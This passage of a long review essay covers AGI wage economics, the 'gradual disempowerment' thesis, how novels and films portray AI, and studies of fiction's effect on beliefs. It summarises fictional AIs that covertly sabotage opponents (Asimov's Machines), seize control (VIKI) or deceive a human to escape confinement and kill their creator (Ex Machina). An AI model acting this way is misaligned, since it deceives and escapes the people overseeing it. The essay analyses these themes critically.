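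Obsolescence stories also contain revolts, but the rebels are usually people. Graham describes "The Chef", a 2021 short film in which an old cook grows fond of the robot he is training, until protesters, including his young assistant, destroy it. In "Seniors 3000" (2022), office workers turn themselves into machines to stay employable, then revolt when their employers discard them. Pohl's forecasters expected this kind of revolt, and history partly supports them, since English textile workers smashed machinery in the 1810s. That history also suggests a weakness in the quieter stories, whose characters tend to accept their fate with little protest.

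### Does trade always leave people a living?

All of this assumes that people could no longer support themselves by working. Some economists doubt this because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The gains depend on how much of one product each party gives up to make another.

An example with invented figures shows how this works.

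| | Reports per hour | Designs per hour | Designs given up for each report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Person | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The machine is five times as good as a person at writing reports and ten times as good at making designs. But the person gives up fewer designs to write each report, and so has the comparative advantage in reports. In an hour, the person can write two reports, which saves the machine a fifth of an hour, enough time to make one design. If the person had spent that hour on designs instead, they would have made only half of one. Employers therefore have a reason to hire people, however good the machines are.

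The same figures imply limits on the wage. Let *P* be the price of renting a machine for an hour. As long as machines write some of the reports, a report costs *P*/10, and nobody will pay a person more than that for one. A person who writes two reports an hour therefore earns 2 × *P*/10, or *P*/5. If there are so many human writers that machines write no reports, the wage can fall further, but not below *P*/10, because people could earn that much making designs.

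Suppose that food, rent and other necessities cost $40 a day and that people work eight hours.

| Rent for a machine-hour | Human wage per hour | Wage per day | Share of necessities it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3 | $0.60 | $4.80 | 12% |
| $25 | $5 | $40 | 100% |
| $100 | $20 | $160 | 400% |

In every row, people have the same comparative advantage and trade makes the economy richer, but in the top row they still can't live on what they earn. So trade doesn't always leave people with a living. Even *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an optimistic post, concedes that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough pay to eat. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives the example of horses, which people still keep for entertainment, though in far smaller numbers than before the car.

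#### Why the rent might stay high

The best-known defender of the optimistic view is the economics writer Noah Smith. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he first posted in 2024 and reposted with clarifications two years later, he argues that good jobs for everyone are possible and perhaps likely, but not guaranteed. His argument requires a constraint that limits AI but not people, and he proposes computing power. In his example, the same amount of computing can provide either $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, while a human doctor provides only $200 worth of care in an hour. Hiring the human doctor still makes sense, because using the computing for medicine instead of engineering would produce $1,000 less value.

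A common reply is that computing will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI and keeps its best uses expensive. That is possible but not automatic. If an hour of machine time rents for $100 and costs $3 to provide, investors have good reason to keep building machines until the rent falls, so it stays high only if something stops them. Smith mentions the cost of a chip factory, which by an industry rule of thumb doubles every four years. He now also describes his post as an argument for some legal limit on data centres, so that they never take too much of the energy and land that people need. Such a limit would make the bottom row of the table plausible, but people's wages would then depend partly on the law.

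Another weakness of the doctor example is that it treats a human appointment as a fifth of an AI appointment, as if five ordinary diagnoses added up to one excellent one. That may be roughly true for reports or bricks, but a patient with a rare disease would probably not accept five wrong answers in place of a right one. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a rebuttal of Smith's original post, objects more generally that economic models rest on simplifications that may fail in a world full of AI.

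#### Cheap reports and expensive bread

The $0.60 wage can also look worse than it is, because prices fall too. When a machine-hour costs $3, a report costs $0.30 and a design $0.60, so an hour's wage buys two reports or one design. An hour's wage buys the same amount when a machine-hour costs $100. Before the machines arrived, an hour of work produced two reports or half a design, so an hour of work now gets people as many reports as before, or twice as many designs.

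The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo generalised this result. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AGI can do every kind of work with enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He divides work into bottlenecks, such as energy and logistics, without which growth would stall, and supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which could stay at a fixed level while everything else grew. In the long run machines do all the bottleneck work, although people may work beside them. A worker with skill *s* who competes with machines then earns

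*W*(*s*) = *A* × CEU(*s*),

where *A* is the value of a unit of computing and CEU(*s*) is the amount of computing needed to replace the worker at the task where that amount is largest. In the example, it takes a fifth of a machine-hour to replace an hour of human report-writing and a tenth to replace an hour of human design. The larger figure is a fifth, so the wage is *P*/5. Workers in supplementary jobs that machines leave alone earn less than this formula gives, since employers would otherwise automate those jobs as well.

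Restrepo's most surprising result is that average wages would be higher than before AGI if computing and human skill were the only scarce resources. Workers could always fence off a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. The economy doesn't need such a zone, so they must earn at least as much outside it. Their share of income still shrinks towards zero. In the example, 100 hours of human work are worth 20 machine-hours. If the economy also has 20 machine-hours, labour receives half of all income. With 2,000 machine-hours, it receives about 1 percent, although an hour's pay still buys the same number of reports.

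The fenced-off zone and data centres both need land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument breaks down if they have to compete for such resources, though he expects AGI to help make more of them available. He adds that the combined income from labour, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But not everyone owns them, and a tenant whose wage falls while the rent rises is worse off even if the landlord gains.

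The most serious danger in the wage example is that cheap machines make reports cheap but may not make food cheap. A person earning $0.60 an hour could afford an excellent kitchen design but be unable to afford food.

#### How far could wages fall?

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a post from a research organisation that studies trends in AI, the chance of this happening within 20 years is about one in three, and within a century two in three. These figures are a guess, as the post makes clear, but the reasoning behind them is easy to check. It uses a standard formula for the output of an economy,

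*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *N*^*c*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1,

where *A* is now the level of technology, *L* is labour (human or artificial), *K* is capital such as factories and railways, and *N* is land. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, which works out as *a* × *Y*/*L*.

Let *a* be 0.6, in line with labour's traditional share of American income. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by a hundred and nothing else changes, wages fall to 100^(−0.4), or 16 percent of their old level. If capital also grows a hundredfold and only land is fixed, the fall depends on land's share, *c*. If *c* is 0.1, wages fall to 100^(−0.1), or 63 percent. Even a millionfold increase in both labour and capital would leave wages at 25 percent, and technology four times as productive would cancel that loss.

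Judging by these numbers, the next few decades could be dangerous mainly because AI workers may multiply faster than the factories, railways and power stations they use. Epoch AI's argument about land applies over a longer period and relies on the fact that technology can't improve for ever. Growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress stops, adding more machines lowers wages. Wages in a human workforce have a floor, since people who can't afford food die and labour becomes scarce again. If machines can do the same work, the floor is the cost of running a machine, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

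The order of events also matters in other models. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, wages depend on a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but they collapse if machines can eventually do everything. They can also fall before that point if automation outpaces investment. In one example in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a human specialist's wage drops from 2.90 to 0.27, in the model's units, as AI goes from minimal AGI to superintelligence.

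Some kinds of work may resist automation for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that mathematics is easy for machines and folding laundry is hard. If automating physical bottleneck work takes enough computing, people could keep doing it for a long time and keep a meaningful share of income. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that pay for measurable tasks falls towards the cost of computing, while tasks that nobody can measure are protected. This protection is fragile, because pay collapses as soon as someone finds a way to measure the work.

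Even if wages fall below subsistence as forecast, people would not necessarily starve. Epoch AI stresses that they could live on dividends, welfare or charity. Whether they would get that money depends on who owns the machines and who makes the laws. Either way, Vonnegut's problem of people not being needed would remain. Restrepo took his title from this problem. If half of us stopped working today, he argues, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

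### Losing influence without a revolt

The most developed non-fiction version of the obsolescence story is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which came out in January 2025. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without a sudden leap in AI or a machine trying to seize power. A leading machine-learning conference published a version that year, *Position* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), whose full title describes the danger as an existential risk.

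Their argument begins with why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. More importantly, these systems have always needed people to function. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the customer earns money from a useful job too. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a follow-up post by Kulveit, focuses on this dependence. Once human thinking is no longer useful, we should expect the systems to serve people less well.

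In the economy, firms that insist on human workers and human oversight lose to firms that don't. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, which is close to life on the *Axiom*, people live well on dividends or state payments, but a growing share of activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and materials, and necessities become unaffordable in an economy that looks rich, as in *Accelerando*.

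Governments need their citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, which gives citizens some power over them. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI for its police and army would depend on its citizens even less. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove that worry, and good surveillance might stop a protest before it starts.

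Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas that ruin the people who hold them have usually died out along with those people. If AI systems write, spread and even consume much of the world's culture, a harmful idea can survive without healthy people to pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues cite as an early example "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. Users shared its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and these texts went into the training data of later models, some of which then imitated Sydney with little prompting.

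Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a democratic government taxed the machines and paid everyone an income, it would move the problem from the economy to the state. People who live on state payments depend entirely on a state that no longer depends on them. This is a strong objection to the remedy in many obsolescence stories, although Brain partly avoids it, because members of his Australian community own their shares instead of receiving an allowance.

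### Who would lose?

A reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that humanity as a whole would keep its economic power even if wages vanished. Machines don't own property by default. If they earn nothing, all income goes to the people who own capital. If they did earn wages, competition among endless copies would push those wages down to the cost of computing, and governments could tax anything above that. The people with money would also decide what culture gets made. The likelier result is therefore a small number of people holding nearly all the power. The post's guess is that a world where AI is technically safe and everyone still loses control is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from unsafe AI.

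This is a good objection to the claim that all people would lose out. The leaders of two superpowers and a few companies, advised by honest superintelligent assistants, seem unlikely to compete until none of them controls anything. But the difference between the two forecasts matters little to people who own no capital. Ownership is also less secure than it looks. English landowners held most of the country's wealth before the Industrial Revolution, and although nobody confiscated their estates, new fortunes from trade and industry overtook theirs. Kulveit and colleagues note that states have often seized property and revoked rights within a few years.

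The same post questions whether handing decisions to machines is bad, since people are selfish and often incompetent, and well-designed AI might pursue their interests better than they do. This is Banks's position, and it depends on the condition he wrote into his novels. The post also suggests waiting, since a slow problem gives people time to understand it and AI to help with it. Waiting would be safer if people kept their ability to act in the meantime, but in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, strikes, taxes and protests lose their force as fast as the danger grows.

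Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes things worse, and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and change course. He proposes the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity, whether or not the machines ever arrive. A country might break into conflict over AI because its citizens believe they are about to become unnecessary, much as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will.

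He is right that resistance could change the outcome, but Kulveit and colleagues don't ignore it. They ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Whether that would be enough is an empirical question, and the fiction is divided on it. Vonnegut's workers rebel and fail, while Pohl's never rebel.

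Nobody in this debate has a convincing remedy. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic response, finds all the known options horrible, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one has a concrete and plausible plan. They do suggest ways to detect the problem, for example by tracking labour's share of income, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much of what people read and watch still comes from other people. Such measurements would at least give a warning that Forster's characters never had, since their air got worse too gradually for them to see the overall decline.

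## Do novels and Hollywood films show different kinds of AI?

Researchers' counts of robots and computers in novels and films partly support what science-fiction readers often say, that novels explore minds, institutions and long spans of time while Hollywood films show villains with bodies. AI on screen usually has a body, often a human one. But most robot servants on screen are loyal to their owners, and some of Hollywood's worst computer villains came from novels. No study has yet compared a matched set of novels with a matched set of films, so any answer has to combine counts that followed different rules.

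### Counting the robots

Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021), in *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, catalogued 108 robots from 134 works. They call these some of the best science-fiction films, but a work only needed a score above 5 out of 10 on the film website IMDb, and the list includes several television series. Their definition of a robot included bodiless computers, but 74 of the 108 (69 percent) were humanoid, and 68 of those could interact with people almost as well as a human could.

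The designer Chris Noessel surveyed 120 films and television shows for *Untold AI* (2018), a series on his blog about the stories that screenwriters neglect. Robots appeared in about 74 percent of the shows and bodiless AI in 42 percent, with 16 percent having both. (One post in the series gives 84 percent for robots, but only the lower figure makes the shares add up to 100.)

The nearest equivalent for books is *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022). Critics and a writer from Japan's science-fiction association chose 115 fictional AIs, 93 of which first appeared in novels and seven in films. Two experts scored each AI on qualities such as consciousness, learning and human shape, and a clustering program used the scores to sort the AIs into four types. Forty percent were like humans, 23 percent were "buddies" such as a talking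 car or the spaceship computer HAL, 22 percent were infrastructure that runs a building or a society, and 16 percent were simple machines.

About 70 percent of the screen robots were humanoid, compared with 40 percent of AIs in a sample made up mostly of novels. The real gap may well be smaller, because the Japanese critics aimed for variety and kept only the original where several AIs were alike, which would remove a lot of androids. The human type also depends on more than shape. Lacia, from Satoshi Hase's novel *Beatless*, looks like a young woman, but the program classed her as infrastructure. Still, the difference is large and in the direction most readers would expect.

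### Counting the villains

The evidence for the claim about villains is much weaker. Of the 59 robots that Saffari and colleagues classed as servants or assistants, 49 were loyal to their owners. That count leaves out robots built as soldiers, which are more likely to be villains, and it gives every robot equal weight, regardless of how much it matters to the plot.

Noessel worked out what each show implied about AI and found 35 messages, which *Untold AI* ranks by frequency. The most common is that AI will be a useful servant, followed by the messages that evil people will use AI for evil and that AI will try to subjugate people. The message that AI will try to eliminate people ranks only fourteenth. Noessel also scored each show's attitude to AI, from −2 for *The Terminator* to 2 for *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, whose android Data is a trusted officer. The average was slightly negative.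 Noessel acknowledges that these are his own judgements, and he gave a series with well over a hundred episodes the same weight as a single film.

In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *Navigating AI Portrayal in Speculative Fiction (1950-2015)*, Beentjes (2023) tried to measure the mood of 39 books by computer, using lists of about 70 words related to "helpful" and 70 related to "doom". Helpful words made up at least 0.1 percent of the text in 27 of the books, but doom words did so in only two. Positive words outnumbered negative ones in all but five books.

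The method is too crude for these figures to be strong evidence. The program was meant to select sentences about AI, but it also selected "It's a nice town with nice people!" from Ira Levin's *The Stepford Wives*. In that novel, men murder their wives and replace them with obedient robots, yet it is one of five books whose score never turned negative. Another book had the most doom words partly because it mentions a planet called Pandora, and "Pandora" was on the list. Beentjes acknowledges these errors. The thesis also covers no films, so it could not have shown a difference between the two media even if the program had worked perfectly.

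| Study | Sample | Bodies | Attitude to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saffari and colleagues | 108 robots, nearly all from English-language screen works | 69% humanoid | 49 of 59 servants and assistants loyal |
| *Untold AI* | 120 films and shows, 103 of them at least partly American | Robots in about 74% | Slightly negative on average |
| Osawa and colleagues | 115 AIs, mostly from Japanese and American novels | 40% of the human type | Every type above the midpoint for friendliness |
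| Beentjes | 39 books | Not counted | More helpful words than doom words |

### What the screen leaves out

Noessel also compared his 35 messages with manifestos in which AI researchers and companies set out what needs attention. In *Untold AI video*, he counted 29 concerns from the manifestos that appeared in none of the surveyed shows. These included how to manage labour markets that AI has upended, who is liable when an AI causes harm, how to make an AI's reasoning understandable, and how to share the benefits fairly. Twelve of the messages matched nothing in the manifestos. One of these, an AI suddenly developing feelings, was the tenth most common message on screen.

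This is the best evidence that films neglect institutions, since liability law and labour markets are both institutional subjects. A similar survey of novels would make it stronger. *Player Piano* and *Manna* are about these subjects, but they are only two books, and most novels with robots may ignore liability law too. The choice of manifestos also affects the result. When Noessel added one that he had helped to write, it matched what is shown on screen better than any of the others did.

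### Two endings for *I, Robot*

Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) and the 2004 film of the same name are useful to compare because they begin with the same laws and reach the same conclusion about them. The book collects nine stories covering about half a century, linked by an interview with an elderly robot psychologist, Susan Calvin. In the last story, "The Evitable Conflict", four Machines plan the world economy. Small things have started to go wrong. A steel company has made 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a food plant in China has laid off workers. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, visits the regional officials and suspects sabotage by a movement that opposes the Machines.

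Calvin tells him that the Machines made the errors on purpose. Each error slightly damages the career of someone in the movement. People have lost control of their future, and Calvin thinks this is probably for the best. Almost all of the story is conversations in offices, and the worst thing that happens to anyone is a demotion.

In the film, a detective in the Chicago of 2035 investigates the death of a roboticist. A central computer called VIKI has concluded, like the Machines, that protecting humanity may mean overriding individual people. It uses the newest household robots to impose a curfew, and they attack anyone who resists. The detective, a young Calvin and a robot named Sonny fight their way to VIKI's core and destroy it.

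The film-makers therefore kept Asimov's idea and changed almost everything that made it hard to film. They replaced a late canal with robots fighting in the streets, which an audience can see, and shortened fifty years to a few days, which gave the hero a deadline. Asimov's Machines are spread around the world, and nobody could remove them without wrecking the economy, but VIKI has a core in one building that a man can reach on foot. The most important change is to the ending. In the book the takeover is permanent and possibly good, while in the film it is bad and over within a night. *Untold AI* notes that Asimov's benevolent outcome never reached the screen, and suggests that a world where everything works may not make an interesting film.

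The book and the film are a less controlled comparison than they seem, because the film started as an unrelated murder mystery called *Hardwired*, and the studio added Asimov's title and laws later. The film is credited only as "suggested" by his book. In the late 1970s, the writer Harlan Ellison wrote a much more faithful screenplay, in which a reporter pieces together Calvin's life. Asimov admired it, and Ellison eventually published it as a book, but no studio would pay to make it. So *I, Robot* could be written for the screen without an uprising, though it is unclear whether enough people would have bought tickets.

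Netflix's *The Electric State* (2025) changed its source in a similar way. Simon Stålenhag's 2018 illustrated novel follows a quiet road trip through an America where people waste away under virtual-reality headsets. The film keeps the novel's girl, robot and headsets, and adds an earlier war in which robots fought people for their rights.

### Characters cleverer than their author

Novelists and screenwriters both have difficulty portraying a mind much more intelligent than their own, as Vinge found. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists have raised by linking its brain to a computer. When he proposed a sequel in which a person gets the same treatment, his editor, John W. Campbell, replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Authors can make a character seem somewhat cleverer than themselves. For example, an author who spends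 a month on a puzzle can have a detective solve it in a second. But that produces a faster mind of the same kind, like the speeded-up dog in Vinge's 1993 essay.

In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vernor Vinge dealt with the problem of depicting the singularity by leaving it out. The characters own devices that enclose them in a bubble where time stops. A few hundred people were inside these bubbles sometime in the twenty-third century, and when they came out, everyone else had gone. Nobody knows whether humanity became something greater or something killed it. Those who entered the bubbles last have far better machines than those who entered a few decades earlier, so readers can see how fast technology was advancing just before everyone disappeared. Fifty million years later, the survivors are still arguing about what happened while a detective investigates a murder.

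*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) includes superintelligence but keeps it at a distance. Vinge divided the galaxy into zones, and the limits on thought and technology weaken farther from the centre. Minds far beyond human ones, called Powers, can exist only at the outer edge. Most of the book takes place farther in, among people and a species of doglike animals that think in packs. A hostile Power wakes and spreads, and the characters know it mainly through the civilisations that fall silent. Because they never understand it, Vinge could write the book without understanding such a mind himself.

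The Polish writer Stanisław Lem came closest to letting a superintelligence speak at length. *Golem XIV* (1981) is written as a scholarly edition of lectures by a computer that the American military built to plan its wars. The computer finds strategy uninteresting and refuses to cooperate, so the generals hand it over to scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It tells them that organisms are only a means for the genetic code to copy itself, and that people could become much more intelligent only by giving up what makes them human. It simplifies its lectures for its listeners, which gives Lem a reason within the story for why they are no cleverer than a human could write. Eventually it stops talking, and nobody can tell whether it has died or advanced beyond contact with people.

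The Australian novelist Greg Egan mostly avoided the problem by doubting that there would be an intelligence explosion. Osawa and colleagues mention him as a writer who used physics and cognitive science to describe how humanity might change. His *Diaspora* (1997) opens with a long account of how software grows a new mind from a seed until the mind recognises itself as a person. The novel's digital citizens live for as long as they like and travel between universes, but they remain people with friends and curiosity. In his story "Crystal Nights" (2008), a billionaire breeds digital creatures at high speed, hoping to control the superintelligence they produce, but they escape into a universe of their own.

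None of these books has much in common with *The Terminator*. But Vinge, Lem and Egan had all trained in mathematics, medicine or computing, and their work is at the intellectual end of the genre, so comparing it with Hollywood's most popular films is unfair. A fairer comparison would be a film like *2001*, whose makers also declined to explain the superior intelligence in their story.

### *Transcendence*, *Her* and *Ex Machina*

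Within about two years, three English-language films took up ideas previously found mainly in the work of such writers. *Transcendence* (2014) is the only one explicitly about the singularity. Terrorists opposed to AI fatally poison the researcher Will Caster, whose wife, Evelyn, copies his mind into a computer. He makes a fortune on the stock market, builds a laboratory under a desert town and invents microscopic machines that heal the sick but also let him speak and act through the people he has cured. Soldiers and the surviving terrorists attack, Evelyn infects him with a computer virus, and networks fail worldwide. The last scenes suggest that he meant well all along.

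For its first hour, the film raises the serious question of whether anybody could tell if a superintelligence was still the man they knew. It then drops the question for an armed siege. Caster also becomes much less capable when the plot requires it. He can rebuild a human body from dust but has trouble with a small force carrying mortars. *Untold AI* describes this as a general problem with superintelligence on screen. A mind that can outthink everyone at every step leaves the other characters nothing to do, so writers make it less intelligent than they claim, or so new that it still has weaknesses.

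*Her* (2013) avoids the problem because nobody in it has to defeat the AI. Theodore, a lonely man who writes other people's letters for a living, falls in love with Samantha, the operating system on his phone and computer. Samantha has no body, which made it easier for the director to replace Samantha Morton, the actress who spoke the part on set, with Scarlett Johansson after filming. Samantha learns quickly. Late in the film she tells Theodore that she is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them. Then all the operating systems leave for a place that she cannot describe to him.

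The ending of *Her* is very close to that of *Golem XIV*, and it shows that a film can suggest a vastly greater mind without showing one. *Untold AI* describes *Her* as the only film in its survey in which an AI outgrows people and loses interest in them. It considers this one of the best results to hope for from an uncontrolled AI, but an unlikely one, because a system with ambitious goals would more probably treat people as resources.

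*Ex Machina* (2014) dramatises a question that researchers have discussed for years, which is whether people could safely keep a clever AI in a sealed box if it were allowed to talk to them. Nathan, the head of an internet company, invites an employee named Caleb to his remote house to judge whether Ava, a robot Nathan has built with a woman's face, is conscious. The real test is whether she can persuade Caleb to help her escape. She does it by seeming to fall in love with him, then kills Nathan and leaves Caleb locked inside the house. Noessel ranks the film sixth among the shows closest to the science because it dramatises the researchers' question, though a summary of the plot makes it sound like the usual Hollywood story.

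Ava's body matters to the plot of Ex Machina because Nathan uses it to attract Caleb during the test. He designed her face around Caleb's search history. She shows no hatred of people in general, and once outside she walks into a city. Of the three films, this one gives the AI's body the largest role and also shows most precisely how an AI might get past its keepers.

### Films of 2025 and 2026

In more recent films, AI still mostly has a body, though many of the machines are sympathetic. *Fiction meets fact*, a study of current films and series, finds that they often give humanoid robots and AI human emotions and intentions. In *Companion* (2025), a woman discovers that she is a rented robot whose boyfriend has altered her settings so that she will kill a man for him. The audience sympathizes with her, and he is the villain. *M3GAN 2.0* (2025) brings back a murderous doll from an earlier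 film to fight a worse robot built by the army. *Tron: Ares* (2025) sets a digital soldier who wants to live against another who follows orders. *I, Robot* had used the same arrangement with Sonny and VIKI. It gives the audience one machine to like and another to fear, which may be one reason why friendly robots are so common in the counts.

*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) comes closer to showing an AI without a body. Its AI, the Entity, exists on networks everywhere, spreads false information and takes over the nuclear weapons of one country after another. This makes it more like the infrastructure type in novels, but the plot still depends on physical objects that give the hero something to do, as it did with VIKI's core. Tom Cruise's character dives to a sunken submarine for the Entity's original code, and the film ends with the AI trapped in a handheld device.

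*Mercy* (2026) is about an institution, a court with an AI judge. A detective accused of murdering his wife has ninety minutes to convince the judge that he is innocent, or the court will execute him. The judge has no body but appears on a screen with the face of the actress Rebecca Ferguson. Automated justice is one of the subjects in the manifestos that Noessel read, and the film turns it into a thriller. *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026) is a comedy in which a man from the future recruits customers in a Los Angeles diner to stop a dangerous AI. It mocks people's attachment to their phones at least as much as it mocks AI.

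### Why films prefer bodies

The simplest explanation is that films employ actors. Viewers read thoughts from faces, whereas a novelist can state what a computer is thinking. Androids are also cheap to film. *Untold AI* points out that a few lines of dialogue can establish that an actor is a robot, without make-up or computer graphics. *Her* shows that a voice can be enough, but the voice was exceptional and the camera stayed on Joaquin Phoenix's face for most of two hours. The use of actors is a good explanation for why AIs in films often have bodies, but it doesn't explain why they are often villains, since actors can play friendly robots just as easily.

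Running time is the usual reason people give for the missing institutions. A two-hour film has room for roughly a fifth of the words in an ordinary novel, and much of that has to be dialogue. If time were the main constraint, long television series should resemble novels more than films do. One of them does. *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) ran for more than a hundred episodes and came first on Noessel's list. It follows a surveillance AI that the American government uses against terrorism, and later a rival AI that quietly takes over much of the country. But eight of the ten places on the list went to films of ordinary length, so a lack of time does not prevent a film from getting the ideas right. (The ranking multiplies accuracy by critics' ratings, so it also rewards good films in general.)

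Money probably explains more of the difference. Cinemas keep about half of ticket sales, so by a common rule of thumb a film has to earn about twice what it cost to break even, and more if advertising is included. *I, Robot* cost about $120 million, so it needed about $240 million, or 39 million tickets at the 2004 average American price of $6.21. *Her* cost about $23 million and needed fewer than six million tickets. A publisher can make a profit on a novel with several thousand readers, so a novel can end with a discussion of surplus steel more easily than a film that has to sell 39 million tickets.

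AI villains also suit films made for large audiences. *Untold AI* calls AI an "easy" villain because hating it does not condemn any country or ideology. A studio that wants to sell the same film in America, Europe and China has good reason to prefer a computer to a foreign army. A villain that can be defeated also gives the story a clear ending, which *Golem XIV* does not have.

If budgets explain the difference, low-budget films should resemble novels more than expensive films do. The three films of 2013 and 2014 fit this pattern, because *Her* and *Ex Machina* cost far less than *Transcendence*, which ends in a siege. Three films are very little evidence, though, and *WALL-E* was an expensive family film even though its story is about obsolescence.

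### Exceptions on the page

Novels with violent robots are easy to find. Daniel H. Wilson, who has a doctorate in robotics, wrote *Robopocalypse* (2011) as a history of a war in which an AI called Archos turns cars, lifts and household robots against people. It is one of the few books that Beentjes found negative at both the beginning and the end. It may be the exception that supports the rule about money, because Steven Spielberg's studio bought the film rights before the novel came out. (Nobody has yet made the film.)

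Older examples are harder to explain that way. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* is based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, in which the computer already holds the world hostage with nuclear missiles. *Demon Seed* (1977), in which a computer imprisons and rapes a woman, comes from a novel by Dean Koontz. The computer in Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) is crueler than any in film. It has killed all but five people and keeps those five alive to torture them. Film-makers chose the malevolent computer from a literature that also included Lem's work.

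### How many people each one reaches

| Film | Approximate cost | Takings worldwide | Tickets sold in the US and Canada |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *I, Robot* (2004) | $120 million | $353 million | 23 million |
| *Her* (2013) | $23 million | $48 million | 3.1 million |
| *Transcendence* (2014) | $100 million | $103 million | 2.8 million |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | $15 million | $37 million | 3.0 million |

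The last column estimates tickets sold by dividing each film's takings in the United States and Canada by the average ticket price in the year of its release there. *I, Robot* sold more than twice as many tickets as the other three films together. Asimov's book had a first printing of 5,000 copies and has sold steadily ever since, but it would need an enormous readership to match the film's audience, which also includes two decades of viewers on television, disc and streaming. Anyone who knows *I, Robot* only by its title is therefore more likely to think of the film's uprising than of the book's Machines.

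A successful novel can still rival a thoughtful film in reach. William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), in which an AI schemes to merge with another and become something greater, had sold more than six million copies worldwide by 2007. That is about twice the number of cinema tickets that *Her* or *Ex Machina* sold in North America. The biggest difference in reach may therefore be between expensive films, which are the most likely to end in a battle, and everything else.

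Novels also reach some of the people who build technology. Osawa and colleagues mention that iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, took its name from Asimov's book, and that the founder of the virtual-reality company Oculus credited several novels, including Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*. But television reaches engineers too. Saffari and colleagues cite a search of a large computer-science library that found 232 papers referring to *Star Trek*.

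## Do films, books and news reports change what people believe about AI?

Films and news reports can change the answers people give about AI, but the changes in most experiments have been small, and few researchers have checked whether they last. Fiction seems to influence which futures people can picture more than which ones they expect.

The most familiar claim about fiction's effect is that it frightens people. Pintér (2026), in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of the research, describes Liang and Lee's 2015 survey of 1,541 American adults. Those who watched more science fiction were more afraid of robots and AI, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences.

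A rival account is that fiction makes technology attractive by showing people a working version of something nobody has built yet. Even a grim story might do this. *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film about virtual reality, helped create enthusiasm for the technology.

Others think fiction gives people words and images but does little to change their beliefs. Emmy Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger ran 20 focus groups in Britain on genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology, followed by 45 interviews. People often mentioned science fiction, but many did so jokingly or critically, and they used it to illustrate a point rather than as a source of facts. Kitzinger later argued that blaming films for the public's fears gives scientists a "sci-fi alibi", because they can then dismiss those fears without answering them.

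### How a story might change a belief

Cultivation is the theory that repeated exposure to similar stories shifts what people think the world is like. The communication researcher George Gerbner developed it in the 1970s to explain why people who watched a lot of television, which is full of crime, tended to see the world as more dangerous. If the theory applies to AI, someone who has seen dozens of robot revolts may come to expect robots to revolt, even if no single film was convincing. Gerbner studied television as a whole, but later researchers have looked at particular genres, including science fiction. The effects are usually modest. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan pooled five decades of this research in 2021 and found an average correlation of about 0.1, so viewing accounted for roughly 1 percent of the variation in people's beliefs.

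Narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, can influence beliefs in a single sitting. Psychologists think absorbed people argue less with what the story implies. In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave people a story about a murder in a shopping mall, and the most absorbed readers tended to hold beliefs that matched it. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

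Science fiction may influence beliefs less than realistic fiction does, though. David Rapp and colleagues found that people use information from fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they use information from realistic ones. Perhaps people find it easier to keep an obviously invented world separate from the real one.

### One film about one robot

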